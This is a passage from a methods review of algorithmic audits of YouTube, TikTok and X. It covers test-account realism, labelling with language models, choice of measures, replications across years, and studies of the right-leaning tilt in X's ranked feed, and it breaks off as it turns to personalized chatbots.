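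A stricter margin might be 0.42 million, half the smaller training-set effect. If signing in made no difference, an experiment would need roughly 45 trees per configuration to have an 80 per cent chance of passing at this margin, compared with the four that Chandio and colleagues had. With five puppets per tree, the signed-in half would need 225 accounts and cost $1,800 a month, which many research teams could afford.

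This estimate is rough because four trees are too few to estimate reliably how much trees vary. The team calculated the intervals by resampling its data a million times, but resampling can't replace the variation that more trees would have shown. The experiment's 14,000 recommended videos don't solve this either, since they came from only eight trees.

### Checks that auditors can report

Auditors can measure noise by running copies of every account, as Chandio and colleagues did. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* ran two accounts that behaved identically, each watching 250 videos per session in four sessions about a day apart. The team used the share of videos that the two accounts did not have in common as the noise level for judging its other experiments. It also repeated some experiments with new accounts, because a single pair cannot show how much the noise varies.

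Auditors should also show that the training worked. If a puppet's recommendations don't change, the platform may be ignoring that kind of history, or it may never have recorded it. The bots in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) can collect recommendations from YouTube's welcome page before and after watching videos, which provides a simple check. A control puppet that watches random videos would make the check stronger, because a new visitor's homepage changes after any viewing. The TikTok team used European data-protection law to request its bots' records, which suggested that TikTok had not counted some of their likes and follows.

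Neither check shows that a platform treats puppets like people, because both compare puppets only with other puppets. Another of Chandio and colleagues' experiments has the same limitation. Bot-detection tools often look for missing mouse clicks, so the team compared puppets that clicked on recommendations with puppets that loaded the links directly. The team found no significant difference, but the result would have been the same if YouTube had recognized both kinds as bots.

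Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in their AI agents' behaviour cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This works if the bias adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, but if the platform responds less to an account's stated age once it classifies the account as probably automated, the estimated effect of age will be too small.

The best remedy is to calibrate test accounts against real users. *Auditing the audits* shows how far test accounts can be from ordinary behaviour. In one earlier audit of Twitter, each test account followed between 55 and 59 accounts and read at least 15 tweets per session. Volunteers who recorded their timelines through a browser extension read a median of 30. *Auditing the audits* used the volunteers' data to train a model of which tweets people like or share, then simulated timelines for 6,363 real Twitter accounts.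 It varied session length and the number of accounts followed, and concluded that auditors need realistic values for both. The simulation treats each session as independent, so it can't show how the effects of unrealistic behaviour build up through the feedback loop.

An auditor could calibrate more directly by copying volunteers' histories. With permission, the auditor would replay each volunteer's recent YouTube viewing on several signed-in puppets and several cookie profiles, then record the homepages of all these copies and the volunteer at the same moment. Differences between copies of the same kind would be the noise baseline. If a volunteer's homepage differed from the copies' homepages by more than the baseline plus a margin chosen in advance, the auditor would know that the puppets were a poor substitute for that person. The auditor could also compare the two kinds of copy to see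 whether signing in brought the puppets' homepages closer to the volunteer's.

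## How labels, summary measures and dates change the result

Even a perfectly realistic test account produces only a list of recommendations. To turn the list into a finding, auditors must decide which videos count as extreme, how to summarize the recommendations and which earlier results to compare them with. Any of these decisions can change the finding even if the recommendations stay the same.

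### Labels for channels and labels for videos

Many YouTube studies label whole channels, which saves work because one decision covers thousands of videos. But if a podcast interviews a comedian one day and an anti-vaccine campaigner the next, both episodes get the same label. *YouNICon* (2023) collects 596,967 videos from 1,912 channels that Ledwich and Zaitsev's project had listed as producing conspiracy content. It also labels 3,161 videos by hand as being about a conspiracy or not, because a channel's label doesn't show which of its videos are.

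Channel labels also go out of date. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) studies YouTube accounts repurposed for deception and profit. If a cooking channel starts posting investment scams, an auditor using an old list will still count its videos as cooking.

Haroon and colleagues scored each video's political slant using the political accounts followed by people who shared it on Twitter. This works for obscure channels that nobody has classified, but it measures a video's audience rather than its content. If conservatives share a Democratic senator's speech to mock it, the speech can score as right-wing.

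Scores based on few shares are also fragile. The team required more than 12 partisan accounts per video. At the minimum of 13, with 11 on the right and two on the left, the slant is $(11-2)/13 = 0.69$, or "very right". If one of the 11 had been on the left instead, the slant would be 0.54, or only "right".

A slant score also can't distinguish a Republican senator's speech from a white supremacist's if the same people share both. This helps explain how the team could find a growing proportion of recommendations from channels listed by hand as problematic while the average slant hardly changed.

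Hand-made lists of problematic channels omit any that their makers never looked at. Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations come from problematic channels throughout a trail, but the list covers 40 per cent of those recommendations early in the trail and 20 per cent later. The measured share then falls from 2 to 1 per cent, although the true share is constant. Haroon and colleagues think such gaps explain why problematic recommendations seemed to decline late in their trails.

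### Language models as labellers

Labelling videos by hand is slow. For *MetaHarm* (2025), ten trained students spent four months classifying 19,422 YouTube videos, and most videos had only one labeller. Pecher and colleagues collected more than 80,000 TikTok videos, too many to label by hand, so they used a language model instead.

Some tests of such models are encouraging. The model in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) rated the values expressed in 4,503 posts from X and came closer to the human consensus than individual human annotators did, with a typical error of 1.45 points against their 1.74. GPT-4.1, the model Pecher and colleagues used, identified a video's topic correctly 95 to 98 per cent of the time.

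Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, got much weaker results. Their test accounts posed as users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. Native speakers judged 300 of the videos as harmful or not, and the team compared four models with these judgments using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

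where $p_o$ is how often two labellers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.42 when it received eight still frames with the caption and transcript. With text alone it scored 0.17.

The human annotators labelled about a third of the videos harmful. If the model also flagged a third, a kappa of 0.42 would mean that it agreed with the annotators on about 74 per cent of videos, and that the annotators considered nearly four in ten of its flagged videos harmless. Stronger models than these four now exist and may do better.

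The contrast with GPT-4.1 probably comes more from the task than from the model. Pecher and colleagues found their test videos by searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", which brings up clear examples. It is harder to judge whether a video from an ordinary feed is harmful.

Saffari and Pierri then used Gemini to label a sample of about 5,200 videos. When they gave it the full video instead of eight frames, the estimated share of harmful videos rose by 3 to 12 percentage points. For the French accounts with a stated age of 16, it rose from 28.1 to 35.1 per cent. The larger sample has no human labels, so we cannot tell which estimate is more accurate.

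Correcting for the model's errors in each country changed a ranking. Before the correction, Italian accounts had the highest rate of harmful videos at every age. Afterwards, French accounts had the highest rate among 40-year-olds, at about 49 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for Italian accounts. The model also refused to label about 1.1 per cent of videos. Among refusals that the team could trace to a search category, the rate was highest for nudity, so the estimates probably miss some of the most explicit material.

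*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. It tested 2,361 hypotheses using 13 million labels from 18 models, across 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science. Even with the most capable models, about 31 per cent of the conclusions differed from those that human labels supported. The labelling errors hid real differences more often than they produced false ones. For some models, the risk of a wrong conclusion was over 65 per cent when the task was to classify political ideology, which many YouTube audits need to do.

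A dishonest auditor can also pick whichever labelling model and prompt give the desired result. By choosing among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect. Auditors should therefore choose the model and prompt before they see any results, and report every version they tried.

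Researchers can also check a model's labels against human labels for a random sample. *Chameleon Channels* used human labels for a random 10 per cent of channels to measure the model's error rates, then used those rates to correct its estimate of how many channels had been repurposed. Baumann and colleagues found that statistical corrections of this kind reduce false positives but can make researchers miss many more real effects.

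### Average slant, share and reach

With the labels settled, an auditor can report the average slant of the recommendations, the share that are problematic, or the reach, meaning the share of users who got at least one. A small share can produce a large reach. If each recommendation has a 2.5 per cent chance of being problematic, the probability that a user gets at least one in 20 is

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40.$$

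"Only 2.5 per cent of recommendations are problematic" and "40 per cent of users get problematic recommendations" can describe the same data. The second figure, reach, grows as users get more recommendations. It would be 92 per cent after 100 recommendations, so a reach figure means little unless the auditor says how many recommendations it covers.

The calculation assumes that recommendations are independent, but a recommender responds to what a user has already watched, so problematic videos tend to cluster in some accounts. The table shows how much clustering can matter for 200 invented users who get 20 recommendations each. Of the 4,000 recommendations, 100 are problematic and have a slant of +0.9 unless the table gives another value. The rest have a slant of zero.

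| Who gets the problematic videos | Average slant | Share of recommendations | Users reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five users get nothing else | 0.02 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| They are spread at random | 0.02 | 2.5% | about 40% |
| 100 users get one each | 0.02 | 2.5% | 50% |
| They are spread at random, half at +0.9 and half at −0.9 | 0 | 2.5% | about 40% |

The first case is arguably the most worrying, although it has the lowest reach. Average slant is the least informative measure here, because the problematic videos barely change it, and don't change it at all when the two sides cancel out.

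In the Haroon audit, 36.1 per cent of puppets encountered a problematic channel, close to the calculated 40 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the calculation used 2.5 per cent, which was the highest share at any step of the trail rather than the average. Readers can see whether problematic videos are concentrated in a few accounts if an auditor reports share, reach and the number of these videos that the most exposed accounts received.

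### YouTube before and after 2019

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. The videos stayed on the site. By the end of the year, the company had made more than 30 changes for this purpose, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. Up to nine outside evaluators rated each sample video, and YouTube trained models on their ratings to find similar videos.

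YouTube reported that US watch time of borderline videos from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by 70 per cent on average between January and the four weeks ending on 14 October. This measure leaves out viewing that starts from a search, a subscription or an outside link, and Chen and colleagues later found that subscribers accounted for most viewing of extremist channels. If non-subscribed recommendations had supplied 40 per cent of all viewing of borderline videos, and other viewing had not changed, the 70 per cent drop would have reduced total viewing of these videos by 28 per cent.

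Even YouTube's own unit of measurement is uncertain. In June 2019, its post *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported an earlier drop of over 50 per cent. The copy on Google's Indian blog reports a drop in views, while the version on YouTube's main blog reports a drop in watch time.

Outsiders who wanted to check the claims had to label videos themselves. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) built a classifier for conspiracy videos and tracked for a year what YouTube recommended beside videos from more than a thousand popular information channels. The study measured exposure, so even without errors it could not directly confirm a drop in watch time.

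Researchers can't pool studies from before and after these changes as if they had measured the same system. If the share of extreme recommendations was 4 per cent before and 1 per cent after, an average of 2.5 per cent would describe neither period. No single date in 2019 separates the two periods, because YouTube introduced the changes gradually. They started in the US, then spread to other English-speaking countries, and were only beginning to reach France, Germany and Brazil by December. The Ribeiro crawl ran during this rollout, from May to July 2019. Meta's temporary measures in 2020 caused a similar problem within a single experiment.

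### A 2019 audit repeated in 2021

Repeating an old audit with the same method detects change better than comparing unrelated studies. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2022) partly repeated an audit that Hussein and colleagues had run in mid-2019. It reused the earlier audit's five conspiracy topics, its labelling scheme, some of its search queries and the starting videos that still existed. In March 2021, ten signed-in bots per topic each watched 40 videos promoting the conspiracy theory, then 40 debunking it.

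The team scored each recommended video as 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average score for the top six recommendations towards the end of the promoting videos.

| Topic | Mid-2019 | March 2021 | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | No |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | No |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | No |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Better |
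| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 | Worse |

The average across all topics did not change significantly (−0.07 to −0.04). Srba and colleagues had expected an improvement because of YouTube's promises, but concluded that there was none overall.

This is weaker evidence against YouTube than it seems. The first audit took place months after YouTube started changing its recommendations. If misinformation fell sharply in the spring of 2019, both audits came too late to measure the fall. The bots in 2021 also watched twice as many videos promoting misinformation as the earlier bots, which could have made their recommendations worse. The two teams may also have labelled videos slightly differently. When the second team relabelled the original starting videos, its members agreed with each other (kappa 0.82) more than with the first team (0.69).

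Videos debunking misinformation fell from 29 to 9 per cent of the vaccine recommendations, while videos promoting it rose from 1 to 8 per cent. New videos probably account for some of the changes. By 2021 the pandemic had changed what people posted about vaccines, and searches for chemtrails returned videos about a new Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. Srba and colleagues suspected that changes in content mattered most, but could not separate them from changes in the algorithm.

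Debunking videos helped in most cases. After the bots watched them, the average score of the top ten recommendations improved from 0.01 to −0.27. Much of the improvement came right after the first debunking video, which fits the recency bias that Chandio and colleagues found.

The comparison with 2019 uses only hand labels. For the homepage results, and to track how quickly recommendations changed as the bots watched more videos, the team also used labels from a classifier that was 82 per cent accurate in tests. In those tests, it wrongly flagged 55 of 1,459 neutral videos (3.8 per cent) as promoting misinformation. The team then applied it to 13,801 unlabelled videos. At the same error rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 520 even if every video had been neutral, but it flagged only 478 in total. The error rate therefore can't have held for the new videos, and it can't be used to estimate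 how many of the 478 really promoted misinformation.

Auditors also need to label videos soon after collecting them. About a year after the experiment, 14 per cent of the videos promoting misinformation had disappeared from YouTube, compared with 1 per cent of those debunking it. Anyone who labelled the same recommendations later would have found less misinformation.

### TikTok after three years

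*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to reproduce several audits of the For You page, mainly one that Boeker and Urman published in 2022 and the bot experiments by Vombatkere and colleagues. In January and February 2025, more than three years after Boeker and Urman's experiments, the team retested how location, watch time, likes and follows affect recommendations. It used pairs of bots that differed only in the factor being tested.

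The original audits were hard to rerun. The published code for one was missing the design of its database, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long some bots should watch each video. Boeker and Urman had told some bots to look for a sports event held in the year of their audit, so those bots needed new interests for the rerun. By then, about one video in four was an advertisement, and one in 20 was a livestream. TikTok banned five bots towards the end of the rerun and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the team had to abandon the audit there.

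| | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following creators | Watching videos for longer |
| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little extra | Strong when bots watched a video four times over |
| Similarity between feeds of identical bots | 35% | 10% |
| Share of videos matching the user's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

The reproduction team confirmed only the last finding. The others may have failed to replicate because TikTok changed its algorithm, because the original method was flawed, or both. In some of the earlier tests, bots watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of other videos, and the reproduction team corrected this.

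The team later requested the bots' account data. The viewing histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Likes and follows that ordinary users made on TikTok's website were also missing, while those made in the phone app appeared as expected. This suggests a problem with the website rather than a response to bots.

A gap in an export makes the study's main result doubtful, though it does not prove that the recommender ignored the missing action. Watching may have seemed to affect recommendations more than following did because TikTok's recommender never took the follows into account. Without the exports, the team could easily have reported a change in TikTok's algorithm.

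The choice of measure also affected the result. The team expected a personalized feed to move from popular videos to niche ones. But when bots watched randomly chosen videos for longer, the average view count in their feeds fell by only 2 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the control bots. By this measure, longer watching seemed to make feeds less personalized, but it had the strongest personalizing effect of all when the team measured shared hashtags instead.

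The choice of similarity measure could also make the effect of location look huge or moderate for the same recommendations. With a strict measure of shared hashtags, the feeds of bots in other countries were mostly about a tenth as similar to US feeds as US feeds were to each other. With a looser measure that counted any matching hashtag, they were about 65 per cent similar to US feeds, which were 80 to 90 per cent similar to each other.

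### The cost of continuous audits

Both reproduction teams want audits to run continuously. When two snapshots are years apart, an auditor can't tell whether a change was sudden or gradual, or which announcement or news event it followed. Haroon and colleagues built a website to publish daily YouTube recommendations for left, moderate and right puppets. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) applied regular checks to a different kind of system, repeatedly testing how language models from OpenAI and DeepSeek moderated text about 421 social issues. The tests confirmed changes that the companies had announced and detected others that they hadn't.

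The main resource an audit needs is people's time. Saffari and Pierri spent about $50 on some 10,500 usable verdicts, or roughly half a cent each. But six volunteers each spent around five days producing the 300 human labels. Refreshing those labels every month would take about 360 days of work a year, plus programmers' time to repair the bots whenever the platform changes its pages.

If an auditor switches to a newer labeling model partway through a long-running audit, the measured share of harmful videos can jump even though the feed hasn't changed. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the old model or by having both models label the same saved videos before switching.

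Continuous data would show when recommendations changed but not why, since a flood of new videos can look like a new ranking rule. Recording what people upload on the same topics at the same time would help, though it adds to the cost. For most research teams, running a few matched accounts all year would be more realistic than a permanent large audit. The team could keep the recordings and pay for human labels and a larger experiment only when the feeds change by more than they normally vary.

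## X's feed measured by several methods

X has a "Following" feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This is a plausible neutral baseline for the ranked "For You" feed, which also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. YouTube has no obvious equivalent. Company insiders, academics who recruited real users and academics who ran test accounts have all asked whether X's ranking favours one side of politics. Each result needs a date because Elon Musk bought the platform in October 2022 and renamed it from Twitter in July 2023.

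### An experiment inside Twitter

Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared a sample of users who had the ranked timeline with the random 1 per cent of users whom Twitter had kept on its chronological timeline since 2016. The chronological group included nearly two million daily active accounts. In the study, a tweet counted as seen once half of it had been on screen for half a second.

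Between April and August 2020, ranking increased the reach of all the major parties compared in seven countries. In six of the seven, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking raised the Conservatives' reach by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent. In Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

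This result holds for parties but not for individual politicians, whose amplification had no significant association with their party. The two findings are compatible because each person counts only once towards a party's reach, however many of its politicians they see. If every politician reaches 100 people in the chronological timeline and 200 in the ranked one, a party with two politicians whose audiences never overlap goes from 200 people to 400, a gain of 100 per cent. Another two-politician party might also start at 200, but if 100 people see both its politicians in the ranked timeline, it reaches only 300, a gain of 50 per cent.

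For US news, the result depended on who had labelled the outlets. With ratings from AllSides, ranking amplified the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, ranking amplified the partisan left noticeably less than the other groups, which hardly differed from one another.

The experiment probably understates the effect of ranking. As in the Meta experiment, friends' ranked feeds still influenced what the chronological group saw, which made the two groups more alike. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing.

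### Two feeds for the same person

After the takeover, outside researchers compared the feeds without the company's help. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while the team's software fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

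The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Overall, participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less hostile than the ranked feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

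The team measured partisanship as distance from the centre, so a far-left tweet and a far-right one got the same score, and these results don't show which side gains. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed the data from 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants to find out, classifying accounts by who followed them. The ranked feed made right-leaning accounts more visible to both Democrats and Republicans. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones.

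The advantage disappeared once the reanalysis controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. This suggests that the algorithm promoted accounts for their behaviour and connections rather than their conservative politics. But users still saw more right-leaning accounts. If Musk chose which accounts to engage with partly by their politics, controlling for that engagement removes some of the political effect the analysis was meant to detect.

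### Switching the algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to one of X's two feeds in summer 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The researchers did not need X's permission because any user could switch feeds. In all, 4,965 people finished the study.

A subset of participants let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the ranked feed than in the other, a relative increase of about 20 per cent. The share of liberal posts was 1.0 percentage point higher, a relative increase of 3 per cent. Posts from news organizations were less than half as common in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists were more common.

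Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on a combined index of policy priorities and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. They were 5.5 points more likely, for example, to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification and dislike of the other party did not detectably change. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no detectable change in any of these attitudes. Meta's 2020 experiment tested only the switch from ranked to chronological, and it also found no detectable change.

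Small group size does not explain why turning the algorithm off produced a null result alongside the significant one. If turning it off simply reversed its effect, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.02, and the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a fall of that size.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. Participants who switched to the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. It comes from 556 people who shared their account names, so the difference is about ten people.

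The team also could not randomize which feed people had been using before. Only 24 per cent had chosen the chronological feed, and they were older and better educated than the rest. The asymmetry remained after the sample was reweighted to match on such traits, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently.

### Test accounts around the 2024 election

About half of a typical For You feed comes from accounts that the user doesn't follow, and those posts have no chronological counterpart. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, therefore made their own baseline. They created 120 sock puppets in four groups of 30, which followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced mix, or nobody. The puppets, which never clicked on anything, collected 9.79 million tweets from 2 October to 19 November 2024.

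Compared with the balanced puppets, the partisan ones saw more of their own side and less of the other. The team calculated amplification from $E$, the number of times an account appeared per 1,000 tweets, with more weight for appearances near the top of the feed:

$$a = \left(\frac{\bar E_{\text{partisan}} + 1}{\bar E_{\text{balanced}} + 1} - 1\right) \times 100\%.$$

The added 1 keeps rare accounts from producing very large ratios, but it also shrinks the result. An account that doubles from 0.5 to 1 appearance per 1,000 tweets scores 33 per cent rather than 100, so these figures aren't comparable with Twitter's.

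The puppets that followed nobody had a right-leaning feed. Among the 20 accounts they saw most, right-leaning ones supplied 30 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13 per cent. Ye and colleagues call this a default bias. Their figures measure shares of exposure, not amplification, because they did not compare the feed with what people were posting or sharing on X in those weeks. A list of the most popular posts might have leaned the same way.

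Morosini and colleagues compared the two feeds directly, using accounts that also reacted to posts. They wrote 14 persona prompts, each giving the language model GPT-4o an age, gender, race, education, home city and political type. They planned 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in total, but only 826 passed X's verification. From 5 to 28 November 2024, each account was scheduled for four ten-minute sessions a day on each feed. GPT-4o processed every post and determined whether the account liked it, followed its author, opened the replies or ignored it. The accounts logged over 200,000 exposures.

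The table shows how much more common each kind of post was in the For You feed than in the Following feed. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
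| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

Right-leaning posts gained about equally whatever the persona's leaning, which suggests a general tilt more than personalization. The first day's results also suggest this, because left-leaning posts were 22 per cent less common in the For You feed before X knew much about the accounts. Within a week the gap had shrunk to 6 per cent. The ideological comparison is less certain than the overall one because it rests on eight left-leaning personas and six right-leaning ones.

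### Changing one profile field

The team also used the 2024 agents to test whether X treats people differently because of who they appear to be, which scripted accounts usually can't show. One persona is a conservative woman in New York, aged 30 to 49. Some of her accounts matched this description. Others registered a birth date that made her 50 to 64, connected through an internet address in Ohio, or had a man's name. The prompt stayed the same in every case, so GPT-4o kept reacting as the original woman would. Because the team assigned these changes at random, a consistent difference between the groups must start with X's response to the changed field.

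The rule for reacting stays fixed, but the clicks depend on what X shows. If X shows the "older" account more political posts, GPT-4o will open more political threads, and X will respond to that too. The estimate includes this feedback, and should, because a real user would experience it.

The design may still miss part of X's response to a user's age. Before the experiment began, each account followed others from X's suggestions. If X suggests different accounts to older users, their Following feeds will also differ. The outcome in this part of the study is the For You share minus the Following share, so the subtraction would remove some of the effect of age.

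Averaged over personas, changing the profile fields had very little effect. Of 18 average effects (three profile fields times six kinds of post), two were significant. An older age raised the extra toxicity of the For You feed by 0.8 points, and a more urban location lowered the extra polarization by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Of 252 separate estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests rejected the hypothesis of no effect for all six kinds of post. The effects went in different directions, so they largely cancelled out in the average.

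These results are exploratory, as Morosini and colleagues say. Nobody can tell which of the 26 effects are real, and the six tests overlap because every right-leaning post is also political. One persona's location "changed" from California to California. X could hardly have detected this change, because the accounts' addresses were assigned only by state. Future audits could include such dummy changes on purpose to measure how often the method produces false positives.

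### Do the model's own biases cancel out?

GPT-4o is not a conservative woman from New York, and it may react to posts in ways that she would not. An equation shows what the claim by Morosini and colleagues that such biases cancel out requires. Let $b(s)$ be the difference between the agent's expected outcome and the real person's when the profile shows $s$. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{agent}} = \Delta_{\text{person}} + b(s_1) - b(s_0).$$

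The bias cancels only if $b(s_1) = b(s_0)$, meaning that the agent's mistakes matter equally at both ages. X might, for example, show older users more political posts, but only after they have liked several. An agent that rarely likes anything would never trigger the increase, so the audit would find no effect of age even though real users experience one.

The study's main finding, that the effect of age depends on the persona, makes this a serious worry. If that finding is right, the effect probably depends on how the account behaves, and replacing a person's behaviour with GPT-4o's could change it. The agents behaved oddly. They opened the replies to 57 per cent of posts, liked 6 per cent, and followed only 13 new accounts in about 243,000 decisions.

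So the comparison fairly tests how X treats accounts that behave like these agents. It can show that X responds to a profile field, but not how large the response is for people. The amplification figures are even more open to distortion because, as the team acknowledges, GPT-4o's habits may have shaped what X showed.

The 80 per cent rise in toxic posts for left-leaning accounts might be a product of agents that open nearly every argument, but a study of real people found a related pattern. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recorded the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. Among posts from followed accounts, the algorithm tended to promote those expressing values at odds with the user's own, and this tendency was stronger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).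 The team suspects that Democrats reply to posts they object to and that X's algorithm treats the replies as a sign of interest. This remains a hypothesis, since replies were only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but it would explain why left-leaning people and agents both got posts they were unlikely to enjoy.

### Lining up the results

| Study | Data from | Who used the feed | Baseline | Left–right result |
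|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | 2020, before Musk | Real users, randomized by Twitter | Users with a chronological timeline | Right-wing parties gain more in six of seven countries |
| *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, with data from Milli and colleagues | February 2023 | Real users | The same person's chronological feed | Right-leaning accounts gain |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Summer 2023 | Real users | The same person's chronological feed | Conservative posts +20%, liberal +3% |
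| Ye and colleagues | October–November 2024 | Passive puppets | Balanced puppets; none for puppets that follow nobody | Each side sees more of its own; new accounts see more of the right |
| Morosini and colleagues | November 2024 | AI agents | The same account's chronological feed | Right-leaning posts +23%, left-leaning no significant change |

Wherever the baseline is a chronological feed, the right gains more than the left. The two studies that measured shares of posts also found effects of similar size. The 20 per cent increase for conservative posts in 2023 lies within the 2024 study's confidence interval of 16 to 32 per cent. For left-leaning posts, the 2024 interval runs from −15 to +2 per cent, so the result may not differ from the 3 per cent found in 2023. The match is partly luck, since the teams defined political posts differently. Liberal posts made up about 32 per cent of the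 chronological feeds in 2023 and 6.5 per cent in 2024.

The puppet and agent results for left-leaning users seem to conflict because their baselines differ, as they do in the YouTube studies. X can show a left-leaning account far more left-leaning posts than it shows a balanced account, yet no more than the left-leaning account's own Following feed contains.

This does not resolve every conflict. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that ranking amplified tweets from far-left friends by about 22 per cent for far-left participants. The estimate came from only 51 such participants and had an interval of 5 to 43 per cent. The study also compared friends only with one another, leaving out posts from strangers, which now make up half the feed.

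The feed already tilted to the right in 2020, so Musk's purchase did not create the tilt. It is unknown whether the tilt grew afterwards, because the 2020 figures are based on the number of people who saw a party's tweets, the later ones are based on shares of posts, and none of these teams ran the same measurement before and after the sale.

### Several methods or one large study

More data won't correct a flaw in a study's design, but combining different designs can help. Suppose that each study's design puts its estimate off by a typical 10 percentage points. Averaging four studies whose flaws are unrelated would cut the typical error to 5 points. If half of the variance in those errors came from a flaw they all shared, the figure would be

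$$\sqrt{50 + \tfrac{50}{4}} \approx 7.9,$$

so most of the benefit would be lost. Agreement between methods is therefore worth as much as the differences between their weaknesses.

The methods used on X have different weaknesses. Recruited users may be unrepresentative, agents behave strangely, and insiders work for the company. The chronological baseline is also a problem, because years of ranked feeds influence whom people follow. In the 2023 experiment, seven weeks on the ranked feed raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds by 9 points. Comparing a long-standing user's two feeds therefore misses some of the algorithm's past influence. But Twitter's control group had never had a ranked feed, and the agents were new accounts that followed almost nobody new after the first day. Those two studies largely avoid the problem and still find the same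 tilt.

The later studies cover only the United States, mostly around one election, and both estimates of about a fifth depend on language models to label posts. The reanalysis of the February 2023 feeds uses the original study's data, so a fault in that data would affect both. Together, the studies give stronger evidence of the tilt's direction than Twitter's large experiment does alone, but that experiment is still the main source on the tilt's size outside the United States and on the difference between parties and individual politicians.

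This agreement is not evidence that the feed affects opinions. Of these studies, only the 2023 experiment measured attitudes after weeks of use, and its positive result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed. Confirming that result would take another experiment that switches the algorithm on, preferably for new users who have not yet chosen a feed, rather than more audits of what the feed contains.

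## What carries over to personalized chatbots

Chatbots are now personalized too. ChatGPT stores facts about its users, and Gemini can draw on its users' search history, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. To study how the answers differ, auditors can choose from much the same methods as on YouTube or X.

The notation for recommenders needs one change. A chatbot's user writes a prompt $P_t$, so the answer is

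$$Z_t \sim \mathcal{A}(P_t, S, M_{t-1}),$$

where $S$ again stands for account signals and $M_{t-1}$ is whatever the product has kept from earlier chats, which could be anything from a one-line summary to the full text.

Many tests of chatbots leave out $M$ because they send prompts straight to the model through an application programming interface (API). A plain API call is stateless, meaning the model receives the prompt and nothing from earlier conversations.

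| Method for recommenders | Chatbot counterpart | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
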